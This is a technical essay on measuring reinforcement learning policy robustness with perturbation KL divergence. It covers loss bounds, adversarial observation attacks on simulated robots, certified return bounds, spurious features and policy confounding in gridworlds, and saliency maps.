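The average leaves out states that only an attacked agent would reach. The term for different states accounts for them by assuming the rewards there are as bad as R_max permits, which is where the second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from.

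The last step replaces total variation with KL. Pinsker's inequality holds in each state, and because the square root is concave it also holds for averages: the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average KL. The bound becomes

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √( ½ E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL(π(·|s) || π(·|ŝ)) ] )

Each step is sound, so a small enough perturbation KL does guarantee a small loss.

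### How small is small enough?

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the return lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so an attack can reduce it by at most R_max/(1−γ). The bound is informative only when it is below this amount, which requires an average total variation distance below (1−γ)/2. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only when the KL divergence is below (1−γ)²/2.

| γ | Constant, in units of R_max | Largest possible loss, in units of R_max | Total variation must be below | KL must be below (nats) |
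|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the limit of 0.00005 nats corresponds to a policy whose probability of driving on moves from 0.500 to 0.505. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, it corresponds to a shift in the mean action of one hundredth of a standard deviation. Most perturbations of interest change the policy more than this. For the corridor robot, a total variation distance of 0.30 gives an upper bound of 6,000 on the loss, although the actual loss in the clear corridor was about 0.07 and the robot's return always lies between −1 and 1.

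Better algebra removes some of this slack. Run the attacked and unattacked agents side by side from the same state, and link their random draws so that their actions agree as often as possible. If the total variation distance is at most τ in every state, the two runs are still identical after t steps with a probability of at least (1−τ)ᵗ. Summing the rewards that can differ gives, for rewards between 0 and R_max,

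loss ≤ τR_max / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γτ))

This limit never exceeds the largest possible loss. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.005 it is 33 R_max, while the published bound is 100 R_max. At τ = 0.30 the limit is 98 R_max, which is hardly more useful than no bound.

A tighter derivation would not help, because in some environments the agent really does lose this much reward. For example, suppose an agent walks along a ledge, always keeps to the path and earns 1 per step. Under attack, it has a 1% chance at each step of walking off the edge, after which it earns nothing. Its return drops from 100 to just under 50. The perturbation KL is only 0.01 nats, but the small chances of falling add up over a long run. A bound that applies to every environment has to cover cases like this one, so it is far too pessimistic for environments where mistakes are easy to undo.

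### Equal divergence, unequal loss

The converse of the bound fails, since a large divergence does not imply a large loss. An exact formula for the loss, which Andam and colleagues take from earlier work, makes the reason clear. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following π on true observations. If the adversary replaces s with ŝ, then

loss = 1/(1−γ) × E[ Σₐ (π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)) Q(s,a) ]

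where the average is over the states that the attacked agent visits. The KL does not appear in this formula. The loss depends on whether probability moves from better actions to worse ones, and on how much worse they are.

Suppose the robot reaches a fork where both corridors lead to the dock in the same time, and either choice has an expected return of 0.85. If dimming the image changes its probabilities of choosing them from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40), the KL is 0.226 nats, but the expected return stays the same. Suppose instead that the robot is at the top of a staircase, where turning has an expected return of 0.85 and driving straight on has one of −1. If dimming makes the same change to the probabilities of turning and driving on, the KL is the same, but the expected return falls from 0.665 to 0.11.

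Andam and colleagues also derive a bound that retains some of this information. It uses each action's advantage, which is Q(s,a) minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. One term is the expected drop in value over the states visited in unaltered runs. The other is the average total variation distance multiplied by 2γ·max|A|/(1−γ)², where max|A| is the largest absolute advantage. If all actions have the same Q-value within each state, every advantage is zero and so is the bound, however large the KL divergence.

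The new bound can also be looser. In the earlier example, walking off the ledge has an advantage of −100, so the constant is about a hundred times larger than the one based on rewards. A larger constant is reasonable when a single action can lose the entire return, but that does not make the guarantee more useful there.

### Attacks that maximise KL and attacks that minimise value

Zhang and colleagues used simulated walking robots to test how much the distinction matters. They trained the robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, then ran several attacks on the same agents with the same perturbation sets.

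The maximal action difference attack searches for the altered observation with the largest perturbation KL. It ignores rewards, so it needs only the policy. The robust Sarsa attack first estimates Q from the fixed policy's behaviour, then searches for the altered observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated Q in the true state. This search follows the gradient of Q, and a jagged estimate would misdirect it, so the fitting step also penalises sharp changes in Q for small changes in the action.

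| Average reward over 50 runs | Hopper (one leg) | Walker2d (two legs) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,167.6 | 4,619.5 | 5,270.6 |
| Random noise | 2,915.2 | 4,480.0 | 5,648.3 |
| Critic from training | 1,799.0 | 4,589.3 | 5,494.7 |
| KL-maximising | 1,505.2 | 4,469.1 | 1,140.3 |
| Value-guided | 779.4 | 913.7 | 1,036.0 |
| Both combined | 733.8 | 926.8 | 884.1 |

In Walker2d, the KL-maximising attack removed 3% of the reward, about the same as random noise, while the value-guided attack removed 80%. An evaluator who used only the KL-maximising attack would have concluded that this policy was robust. The gap between the two attacks was smaller in Hopper (52% and 75%) and Humanoid (78% and 80%).

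If the KL search came close to the true maximum, the value-guided perturbations in Walker2d had no larger a KL in any given state than the KL-maximising ones, yet they reduced reward about 25 times as much. The table gives no KL values, so the search may have failed in Walker2d, though it worked well on the much larger Humanoid. More likely, the robot can recover from the biggest change to its joint movements but falls after a smaller change at the wrong point in its stride. Each column describes a single trained agent, and rewards varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for the KL-maximising attack in Walker2d was 716). That variation is large enough to explain the gap between the KL-maximising attack and random noise, but not the gap between the KL-maximising attack (4,469) and the value-guided one (914).

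Value estimates help an attack only if they predict how an action will turn out in the true state. PPO's critic estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. An attack based on this critic picks the altered observation that the critic would rate lowest if it were the true state. That rating is a poor predictor of how the resulting action will turn out, and in Walker2d and Humanoid the attack was no better than random noise.

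The robust Sarsa attack is also short-sighted, because Q is calculated as if the policy will see true observations from the next step onwards. Training a second agent as the attacker avoids this. The agent learns to solve the adversary's decision problem, in which each action is an altered observation. When Andam and colleagues used such an agent to attack a Walker2d policy trained with a KL penalty, the policy's reward fell from 6,129 to 400.9, whereas robust Sarsa reduced it to 802.6.

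### Attacking the whole action distribution

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* calls its Bhattacharyya-based attack distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD). Like the KL-maximising attack, DAPGD does not use rewards or values. The paper tests it on a simulated racing car in three tasks and compares it with seven existing attacks, most of them designed for image classifiers.

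After 100 steps of search, DAPGD reduced the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0 when the car had to reach goals, from 42.1 to 33.5 when it had to drive in circles, and from 9.1 to 5.4 when it had to press buttons. An ordinary gradient attack that compares single sampled actions reduced the rewards only to 23.0, 40.9 and 7.0 in the same number of steps. Comparing whole action distributions therefore made the attack clearly more effective.

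DAPGD's advantage over the strongest of the seven attacks is less impressive. The paper reports that DAPGD reduced reward by 18.67% more on average, but most of that advantage comes from the button task, where the reduction was 45% larger. For goals and circles, it was only about 6.5% and 5% larger. None of the seven attacks is value-guided, so the results don't show whether DAPGD would find weaknesses like the one in Walker2d. The paper also measures only reward, although the tasks include hazards the car is supposed to avoid. An attack could make the car less safe without reducing its reward much, or the reverse.

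### Certified lower bounds on return

Attacks can show that a policy is fragile, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. A certificate guarantees a minimum return under every allowed perturbation. In the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified that no allowed perturbation could change any of the policy's greedy actions, so the run and its reward could not change either. They considered a certified reward impossible for most other tasks because the dynamics are too complicated.

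Later methods avoided this by certifying a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this approach to agents whose objective also penalizes variable returns.

The noise makes the distributions of the original and altered observations overlap. If the adversary shifts an observation by at most ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the total variation distance between the two noisy observations is at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If only that observation is altered, everything later depends on it in the same way in both cases, so the distance between the two distributions over whole runs is no larger, whatever the policy network.

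Li and colleagues then find the worst result over all distributions of runs within that distance. They reduce this convex problem to two unknowns. They estimate the necessary averages from simulated runs and add a margin for sampling error, so that the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

In their Lunar Lander tests, where an agent must land a spacecraft, σ is 0.05. A shift of 0.01 then gives a distance of at most 0.08. If returns lie between 0 and a maximum G, the expected return can fall by at most 0.08 G. A shift of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.38. These limits contain no factor of 1/(1−γ)², so they remain useful over long runs.

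The certificate applies to a more restricted adversary, whose budget ε covers the entire run instead of each step. Li and colleagues assume that the adversary uses the whole budget on the first observation, arguing that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. But a faulty sensor gives a wrong reading at every step. Shifting each of 200 observations by 0.01 takes a total budget of 0.14, measured as the Euclidean norm of all the changes together, and the formula then gives a distance of 0.84. The certificate also covers only the smoothed policy, whose added noise may lower its nominal return.

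Performance is measured by (1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)], with a negative β. For small β this is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance of the return, so it penalises variable returns. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for larger budgets, but too much lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious.

### When the divergence ranks danger well

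The perturbation KL predicts lost reward well if the alternatives to the policy's usual action are all about equally bad, both within a state and across states. In the three-state example, a wrong action always reduces the reward by 1 and does no lasting harm, so the loss rises in step with the total variation distance, and the KL ranks the policies in the same order as the loss. Humanoid may be similar, since an agent that balances a complicated body has few harmless ways to move differently.

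The KL predicts lost reward poorly when some deviations are harmless and others are fatal, as they seem to be in Walker2d. The most useful measure to report alongside it is therefore the expected drop in value, Σₐ (π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)) Q(s,a), for the same pairs of observations. This drop is zero at the fork and 0.555 at the staircase, while the KL is 0.226 nats at both. It is negative when a perturbation improves the policy's choice. It requires a good estimate of Q and covers only one altered step, so it cannot replace full runs under attack.

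For those runs, an evaluator should report the nominal return and the return under at least one value-guided and one learned attack, using the same perturbation set as for the KL. Each attack should be tried with more than one setting. Andam and colleagues found the attacks so sensitive to their settings that they used 2,328 attackers against each policy in each task, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per policy and task. The most damaging type of attack also varied between policies. Few evaluators have that much computing time, so they should at least state how many attackers they tried and report the lowest return as well as the average.

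## What a large or small divergence says about spurious features

To find out whether a policy relies on a spurious feature, an evaluator can change the feature and measure the perturbation KL. Assume for now that the change is clean, so that the rest of the observation stays exactly as it was. (Real image edits often change more than one feature.)

### Four possible results

The feature is either relevant or spurious, and the KL is either high or low.

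| | High KL | Low KL |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature | The policy responds to something it needs, though perhaps in the wrong way | The policy ignores something it needs, or another feature stands in for it, or the right action is the same either way |
| Spurious feature | The policy responds to something it should ignore, and may fail when the correlation breaks | The policy ignores the feature, or a second cue hides its dependence |

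The KL measures how strongly the policy responds to a feature, but not whether the feature is relevant to the task or spurious. Suppose the corridor robot stops with probability 0.90 when an amber lamp on the wall is lit, and with probability 0.10 when the lamp is dark. Darkening the lamp in the image gives a KL of 1.76 nats. In one building, a sensor lights the lamp whenever a crate stands around the corner, so the lamp is relevant. In another, the lamp runs on a timer that happened to match the delivery hours during training, so it is spurious. The policy, the images and the KL are identical in the two buildings, so the evaluator has to learn whether the robot should respond to the lamp from another source, such as the wiring diagram.

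Even in the first building, a high KL does not prove that the robot behaves well, because a robot that stopped for a dark lamp and drove on for a lit one would also score 1.76 nats. A low KL can be correct even when the altered feature is relevant. For example, if the evaluator removes a crate 30 metres away, driving on is the right action with or without it.

Formal definitions of the problem also depend on knowledge of the task. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits a robot's observation into a causal feature u, such as the shape and position of the object to pick up, and a shortcut feature v, such as a background texture that always accompanied the object in training. The ideal policy satisfies P(a|u,v) = P(a|u), so changing only v always gives a KL divergence of zero. A researcher can check this equation only after deciding which feature is u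 and which is v.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method, CausalPPO, in which the designer lists the core parts of the state and the policy receives only those. When the spurious features turn into noise at test time, CausalPPO closes 99.8–100% of the performance gap that ordinary PPO shows. Its KL for the excluded features is zero because the policy never receives them. The KL would also be zero for a relevant feature that the designer had excluded by mistake, so it could not be used to detect the error.

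### From a high divergence to a spurious feature

Someone who argues "the KL is high, so the policy relies on a spurious feature" needs four premises:

1. The two action distributions differ by more than measurement noise.
2. Only the feature in question changed.
3. The right action does not depend on that feature.
4. The feature went with the right action during training.

A large divergence, carefully measured, can show that the policy responds to the altered feature. Whether the policy is relying on a spurious feature also depends on the task and the training data. If the right action depends on the feature, the policy may be working as it should. If the feature had no connection with the right action in training, the response is a different kind of fault, such as sensitivity to the tiny pixel changes that adversarial searches find.

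*Spurious Tool Use* counts a cue as spurious only if the tool it favours gives no advantage on the underlying problem. In its experiments, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each training run, one cue appeared on every factual question and on no maths problem. After training, the model received maths problems with and without the cue.

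One cue, a tag that looked like a label from a web index, raised the rate of searching on grade-school maths problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. In an agent trained without the tag, adding it raised the rate only from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the response came from the training correlation rather than the wording of the tag. Accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, which fits the condition that searching doesn't help. There was only one training run per cue, though the other two search-like cues also raised the rate, by 9.5 and 20.1 percentage points.

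Knowing about a correlation in the training data does not replace the measurement either. When the paper attached code-like cues to the maths problems instead, the correlation was just as strong, but the cues caused no clear rise in Python calls on factual questions. The agent had made little progress on the maths problems during training, and the paper suggests that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it has already learned to use that tool well. The strength of the correlation mattered too. A cue that told the agent how to format its answer raised searches on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training examples were search questions, but did not raise them at 70%. The cue at 70% belongs in the bottom right of the table, as a spurious feature that the policy did not learn.

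With images, researchers sometimes infer which features an agent uses from its sensitivity alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) finds directions in which a small change to the observation strongly affects an agent that plays video games. In several games, including JamesBond, moving the observation along such a direction consistently shifted the agent's decision from one particular action to another. The paper concludes that the direction corresponds to a "non-robust feature" that the agent uses, but warns that inferring features from perturbations is subtle in reinforcement learning. A consistent shift is better evidence of a learned feature than a high KL alone, since arbitrary sensitivity could push the agent towards different actions in different states. However, it doesn't show whether the feature predicts the right action.

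Breaking the correlation in the environment itself can show whether a policy's dependence on a feature is harmful. *ReCCoVER* (2022) picks a critical state, sets one feature to a chosen value, which cuts its link with whatever normally causes it, and runs the policy from there. Because the true state changes along with the observation, the reward shows whether the policy still acts well. A task with N features of M values each has N × M such environments, so the method tests only some of them.

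### From a low divergence to an unused feature

The opposite argument, "the KL is low, so the policy does not use the feature", looks safer, but it also needs several premises:

1. The change was large enough, and moved the feature to a value that would matter.
2. The policy was not so confident that its probabilities could hardly move.
3. Nothing else in the observation carried the same information.
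4. The tested observations include those in which the feature would affect the action.

A KL of zero shows only that the policy treats two particular observations alike. Concluding that it never uses the feature would require a KL of zero for every value of the feature in every context.

The premise about other information fails in a simple case. Suppose the corridor robot was trained in a warehouse where every crate had a yellow floor sign and a flashing lamp beside it. Its policy gives stopping a probability of 0.90 if the image shows the sign, the lamp or both, and 0.10 if it shows neither. Crates themselves don't affect the policy. The evaluator starts with an image that shows a crate, a sign and a lamp.

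| Change to the image | Probability of stopping | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove the sign | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove the lamp | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove the crate | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove the sign and the lamp | 0.10 | 1.76 |

An evaluator who tested the sign and the lamp one at a time would conclude that the policy relies on neither, and might suppose that the robot was stopping for the crate. Removing both together shows that the policy depends entirely on spurious features, and that the robot will probably drive into an unmarked crate. The evaluator could have suspected a problem earlier, because the robot strongly preferred stopping even though no single change had any effect.

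Gradients do not help here. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to each input is zero. For a policy built this way, the Fisher matrix F(s) would also be zero there, so the local form of the KL would miss the policy's dependence on its inputs.

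Researchers who trace computations inside language models face the same difficulty. They replace one component's activity with its activity from another run and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that if either of two components is enough to produce the output, breaking one has no effect, but repairing one in a broken network does. If the output needs both, breaking either has an effect, but repairing only one does not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that when either component is enough, a greedy search may find only one of them, because it tests components in turn and leaves each apparently irrelevant one altered. In the robot example, such a search would remove the sign, detect no effect, and leave it out. It would then remove the lamp and attribute the effect to the lamp alone.

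*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines breaking and repairing, and an evaluator can do the same with observations. Adding only the sign to an image with neither cue raises the robot's probability of stopping from 0.10 to 0.90, a divergence of 1.76 nats. If a policy stops only when it sees both cues, the evaluator would instead find the dependence by removing one cue from an image that has both.

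Single edits in both directions are still not enough when more cues carry the same information. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) defines the strength of a set of causal links as the KL divergence between the system's joint distribution before and after the links are cut, with each open end fed an independent random draw from the distribution of the variable that used to supply it. In one example, a sender copies a random bit along 2k + 1 channels and a receiver takes the majority. Cutting any k channels changes nothing, so each channel has a strength of zero, but all of them together have a strength of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

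A robot that stops when it sees at least three of five cues would behave similarly. Removing one cue from the full set has no effect, and neither does adding one to a scene with none. Ten suspected cues have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Changing all the suspected cues at once takes fewer tests. If the KL is high, the evaluator can restore them in groups to find which ones matter. If it is still near zero, the policy probably does not depend on any of them at that observation, unless their effects cancel.

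Averaging can also hide a dependence. Janzing and colleagues consider an output that is 1 when exactly one of two fair, independent coins lands heads. Fixing the first coin still leaves the output at 1 half the time, but once the second coin is known, the first determines the output. An evaluator should therefore compute the KL for each observation and then average the results, rather than average the action probabilities first. *Spurious Tool Use* compares average rates of tool use, so a cue that raised searching on some questions and lowered it equally on others would have scored zero. This could hardly have happened on the maths problems, because agents rarely searched without a cue and so a cue could barely lower the rate.

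### Policy confounding

In the warehouse, the sign and the lamp were redundant because of how people had marked the crates. An agent can also create redundancy through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. The policy influences both what the agent has already observed and what it will observe next, which creates correlations that would not exist if the agent acted differently.

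The main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal, then walks to the right, where it must choose between a green and a purple goal. The reward is 1 for the matching goal and −1 for the other, with a small penalty for every step. The agent sees its location throughout but the signal only at the start, although it can remember past observations. An agent that wandered at random would have to remember the signal, but one that always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple can forget it, because it can infer the signal from its location.

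Suppose a representation keeps some variables, such as the location, and drops others, such as the signal. Formally, a policy confounds this representation if the expected reward or the next-state probabilities, given the kept variables, differ depending on whether the agent reaches those values by following the policy or someone sets them from outside. The second case covers every state with those values, including states the policy never visits. For example, under the trained policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If someone places the agent there, the signal may have been purple, and the reward may be −1.

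Suau and colleagues tested whether agents learn this habit by training them with PPO and then putting a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents' average return over ten trials fell because they continued to the goal at the end of their new path.

The researchers also measured the perturbation KL during training. At each cell, they gave the policy its stack of past observations once with the true signal and once with the other colour. Before training, the KL was on the order of 10⁻⁶ everywhere. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly influenced the policy at the top right of the maze, near the choice of goal. That influence weakened by 30,000 steps and had vanished by 100,000, while the influence at the starting cell kept growing. The KL at the top right was therefore near zero before training because the network hardly responded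 to the signal anywhere, and near zero again at 100,000 steps because the network had learned to use the signal there and then stopped. A single measurement at the end of training would not have shown that the policy had ever used the signal at the top right.

If the correlation comes from the agent's own routine, more varied experience should weaken it, and further tests support this. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn from stored past experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps but did worse when it held only the latest 10,000. PPO agents also coped when random actions replaced 20% of their own during training. But random actions did not fix the problem in every environment, so variety helps only if it breaks the particular correlation.

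Policy confounding can also make an agent use a feature that the task never requires. In a thought experiment by Suau and colleagues, an agent walks a fixed route to a goal and observes both its location and a clock. Once it repeats the same moves every time, the clock alone determines the next one. If the agent learns to read only the clock, altering the clock reading will produce a high KL divergence and altering the location a low one, even though the clock is spurious and the location is relevant.

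### Key2Door and the missing key

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) asked whether changing the training signal could prevent these habits. The study uses three small gridworlds, including Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row and follows the top row to a goal. In the evaluation version, a sign blocks the way and forces the agent into the bottom row, which it never enters on its usual route.

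The third gridworld, Key2Door, is a corridor with locations 0 to 6. The agent has to collect a key at the left end and open a door at the right end. It observes its location and a bit that shows whether it has the key. In the 2023 version, the agent could not see this bit and had to remember whether it had the key. The reward is 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it, minus 0.01 for every step.

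In training, the agent always starts at location 2. It goes left for the key, then right to the door, so it always has the key by the time it reaches location 3. From there on, it can ignore the key bit without doing any worse. In the evaluation, it starts at location 6 without the key, so an agent that uses only its location moves right to a door it cannot open.

Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, using ten random seeds for each setting. Both algorithms sample actions and adjust each action's probability in proportion to a weight. One group of agents used the Q-value as the weight, and the other used the advantage, Q − V, where V is the average value of the situation. With unlimited data the choice makes no difference on average, but real training uses small batches, such as the batches of 32 samples in the PPO runs.

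Consider an agent whose network has come to represent only its location. V is then an average over everything that happens at that location, with and without the key. Let P be the probability of a particular state and action among all those at the location, and let Q̃ be the average value of the others. Then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, and subtracting this from Q gives

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

The advantage of a state and action therefore shrinks as they become routine. Suau calculated it for moving right at location 6.

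| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Q-value training therefore gives full weight to each routine step to the door, which strengthens the habit of moving right at location 6. A step to the right without the key gets zero weight, so it does nothing to correct that habit. Advantage training gives very little weight to the routine step and a large weight to the rare mistake.

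Agents trained with PPO on advantages performed well in both versions of all three gridworlds. Those trained on Q-values performed poorly in the evaluation versions, and REINFORCE gave similar results. Suau then made KL maps by querying each policy twice at every location:

- In Key2Door, the two queries were with and without the key, after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. The maps show that agents trained on Q-values may learn to disregard the key, while those trained on advantages depend on it more.
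- In Frozen T-Maze, Suau flipped the signal in the remembered observations and averaged the KL over 100 episodes. By 100,000 steps, the Q-value agent largely ignored the signal except at the start, whereas the advantage agent used it throughout the maze.
- In Diversion, the comparison was between the top and bottom row of each column. The Q-value agent had learned to ignore the row by 10,000 steps, but the advantage agent kept using it.

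Here a low KL indicates the spurious habit. Suppose a habitual agent at location 6 moves right with probability 0.99 regardless of the key bit, while a careful agent moves right with probability 0.99 if it has the key and 0.01 if it doesn't. Flipping the key bit gives a KL of zero for the habitual agent and 4.5 nats for the careful one. Treating a low KL as a sign of robustness would therefore favor the habitual agent, which fails at the door.

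In a narrow sense, the habitual agent is more robust. If a faulty sensor hides a key that the agent is holding, the careful agent turns back for it, while the habitual agent opens the door as usual. But the habitual agent's KL is zero because it acts the same whether or not it observes a key, so it also fails to respond when the key is missing. Which matters more depends on whether sensor faults or unusual starting points are more common in use.

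In further tests, larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit of using advantages in Key2Door. Suau suggests that this rescaling explains why the PPO agents in the 2023 study failed even though they used advantages.

In Frozen T-Maze, the Q-value agent settled on one path for each signal, whereas the advantage agent continued to vary its route. When routes vary, the agent's location no longer reveals the signal, so the agent still needs to remember it. Advantages may have kept the signal in use by giving rare samples more weight, by keeping the routes varied, or both. The maps don't distinguish between these explanations.

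Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments, because the gridworlds are deliberately simple and built to expose policy confounding. Suau also cautions that using advantages does not guarantee an agent will learn the true causes of reward. The formula for A assumes that Q comes at least partly from complete runs. It would no longer hold if a network that sees only the location also estimated Q.

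### States that the trained policy never visits

On its usual route, the habitual agent in Key2Door takes the same steps and earns the same reward as the careful one. Their logs contain no observation of location 6 without the key, so an evaluator can't tell the agents apart from the logs. Janzing and colleagues prove more generally that when one cause is nearly a copy of another, it adds almost no information about the outcome once the other is known, even if its causal influence is strong. They propose feeding the system combinations of inputs that break the dependence, which is easy with a policy network because an evaluator can query it with those inputs.

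The test observation therefore has to be one that the trained policy never encounters. Restricting B(s) to observations similar to those in the logs would keep it realistic, but it would also exclude location 6 without the key, so the test would not detect the habit. In Diversion, the same restriction would exclude the whole bottom row.

Averaging over the usual route causes a different problem. Even the habitual agent has to read the key bit at locations 1 and 2, because it passes through them on the way to the key and again on the way back. Suppose its KL is 4.5 nats at those two locations and zero everywhere else. The shortest route visits nine states, four of which are at location 1 or 2, so the mean KL is 2 nats. A reader could conclude from that mean that the agent pays close attention to the key bit, although it ignores the bit at the door. Suau's maps avoid this problem by showing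 each location separately.

An evaluator does not have to include every observation a computer could generate. Suau and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar routes through the same environment from changes to the environment itself. In their example, a robot fetches coffee along a corridor and makes copies in a printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. It had visited that room many times, but never on the way to get coffee. A wet floor would test a change to the environment, because the robot had never trained on one.

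An evaluator can reach such states by starting runs in unusual places, as in Key2Door, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or blocking its usual route. At each state, the evaluator can change the feature, record the KL, and then let the policy continue to see whether it still earns its reward. Training has barely constrained what the network does in these states, so two agents that behave identically on their usual route may respond differently there. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test on agents from several training runs.

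## Whether the altered observation tests the intended feature

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the corridor robot relies on the colour of the walls. Real edits rarely change the wall colour alone, although the last section assumed they could. The allowed changes may be too small to recolour a wall, the edited image may be unlike anything the robot saw in training, or the edit may also change the shadows. The KL still measures how much the action distribution changed, but the evaluator may attribute the change to the wrong cause.

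### Small pixel changes and repainted walls

Most robustness tests limit B(s) by a norm, such as the largest change to any pixel. Suppose the evaluator repaints the walls from a brightness of 200 to 120, on a scale from 0 to 255, which changes every wall pixel by 80 levels. Wang's Atari tests allowed changes of only 4 levels, and a set that small would not contain the repainted walls. A policy could be certified to have a KL near zero over the whole set and still depend on the wall colour.

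Raising the limit to 80 levels doesn't solve the problem. If a crate has a brightness of 150, an adversary can raise the crate's pixels to 200 and hide it against the wall. A search for the largest KL would probably find that image, and the resulting value wouldn't measure how the policy responds to paint.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same dilemma for a self-driving car. In training, the car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, so its policy may learn to treat brightness as a sign of heavy traffic. If a special event then brings heavy traffic at night, the resulting state is ordinary but far from the training states in norm. A ball around each training state is either too small to include this state or so large that it makes the policy overcautious.

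They also prove that the choice of set can greatly affect worst-case reward. In some environments with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy optimised against an unstructured set earns at least T/8 less in the worst case than one optimised against shifts in the hidden common cause, however large the unstructured set is. They constructed these environments for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that such losses are common. Their unstructured set also covers transition probabilities rather than observations.

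### Blurred and masked images

If we test whether a policy uses an object by covering it with a grey square, we remove the object but also add the square's colour and edges. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier whose confidence that an image shows an elephant rises when someone adds a grey square. The paper's method blurs the region instead, which adds less new information, but a game never produces a locally blurred frame either.

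Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to all edits of this kind because they bypass the process that turns the state of a game into pixels. Training has not constrained what the network does with the resulting images. If the KL is high after an evaluator masks the robot's view of a lamp, the cause may be the missing lamp or just the unfamiliar look of the masked image.

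### Edits that change more than one thing

Atrey and colleagues sort image edits into three classes. A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving edit changes the state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring a symmetrical scene. A "fat-hand" edit changes the state and unintentionally alters the concept too. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

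An edit can change more than the intended feature, or leave part of that feature in place. A floodlight that brightens the corridor walls also removes the shadows that make crates visible. If someone deletes a crate from the image but leaves its shadow, the robot may still stop because of the shadow, and the low KL would wrongly suggest that it ignores crates.

Semantics-preserving and fat-hand edits change the true state, so they are not perturbations in the sense used so far. The KL divergence can still be computed, but a high value may not indicate a fault in the policy, because the right action may have changed too.

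### A score for every region of the screen

Saliency maps are a good test case because they depend on many such edits. A saliency map is a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus and colleagues made maps for Atari agents by blurring a small region around one pixel, recording how the policy's output changed, and repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction. For a frame of 80 × 80 pixels, that takes 256 edits. The score for each region is

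S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(s) − zₐ(ŝ))²

where zₐ is the logit for action a, which is the network's raw output before the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. They chose logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

This choice makes the score S differ from the perturbation KL. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a blur raises all six of an agent's logits by 1, its probabilities stay the same and the KL is zero, but S is 3. For small changes, the KL is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each action weighted by its probability. S includes any shift common to all actions, and it gives an action with probability 0.001 as much weight as one with probability 0.9. A region can therefore look bright on the map even if blurring it hardly affects what the agent does.

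Greydanus and colleagues tested the maps on agents with a known spurious feature. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints. The two groups looked the same when playing, but their maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers also surveyed 31 students. The share who judged the control agent to be more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

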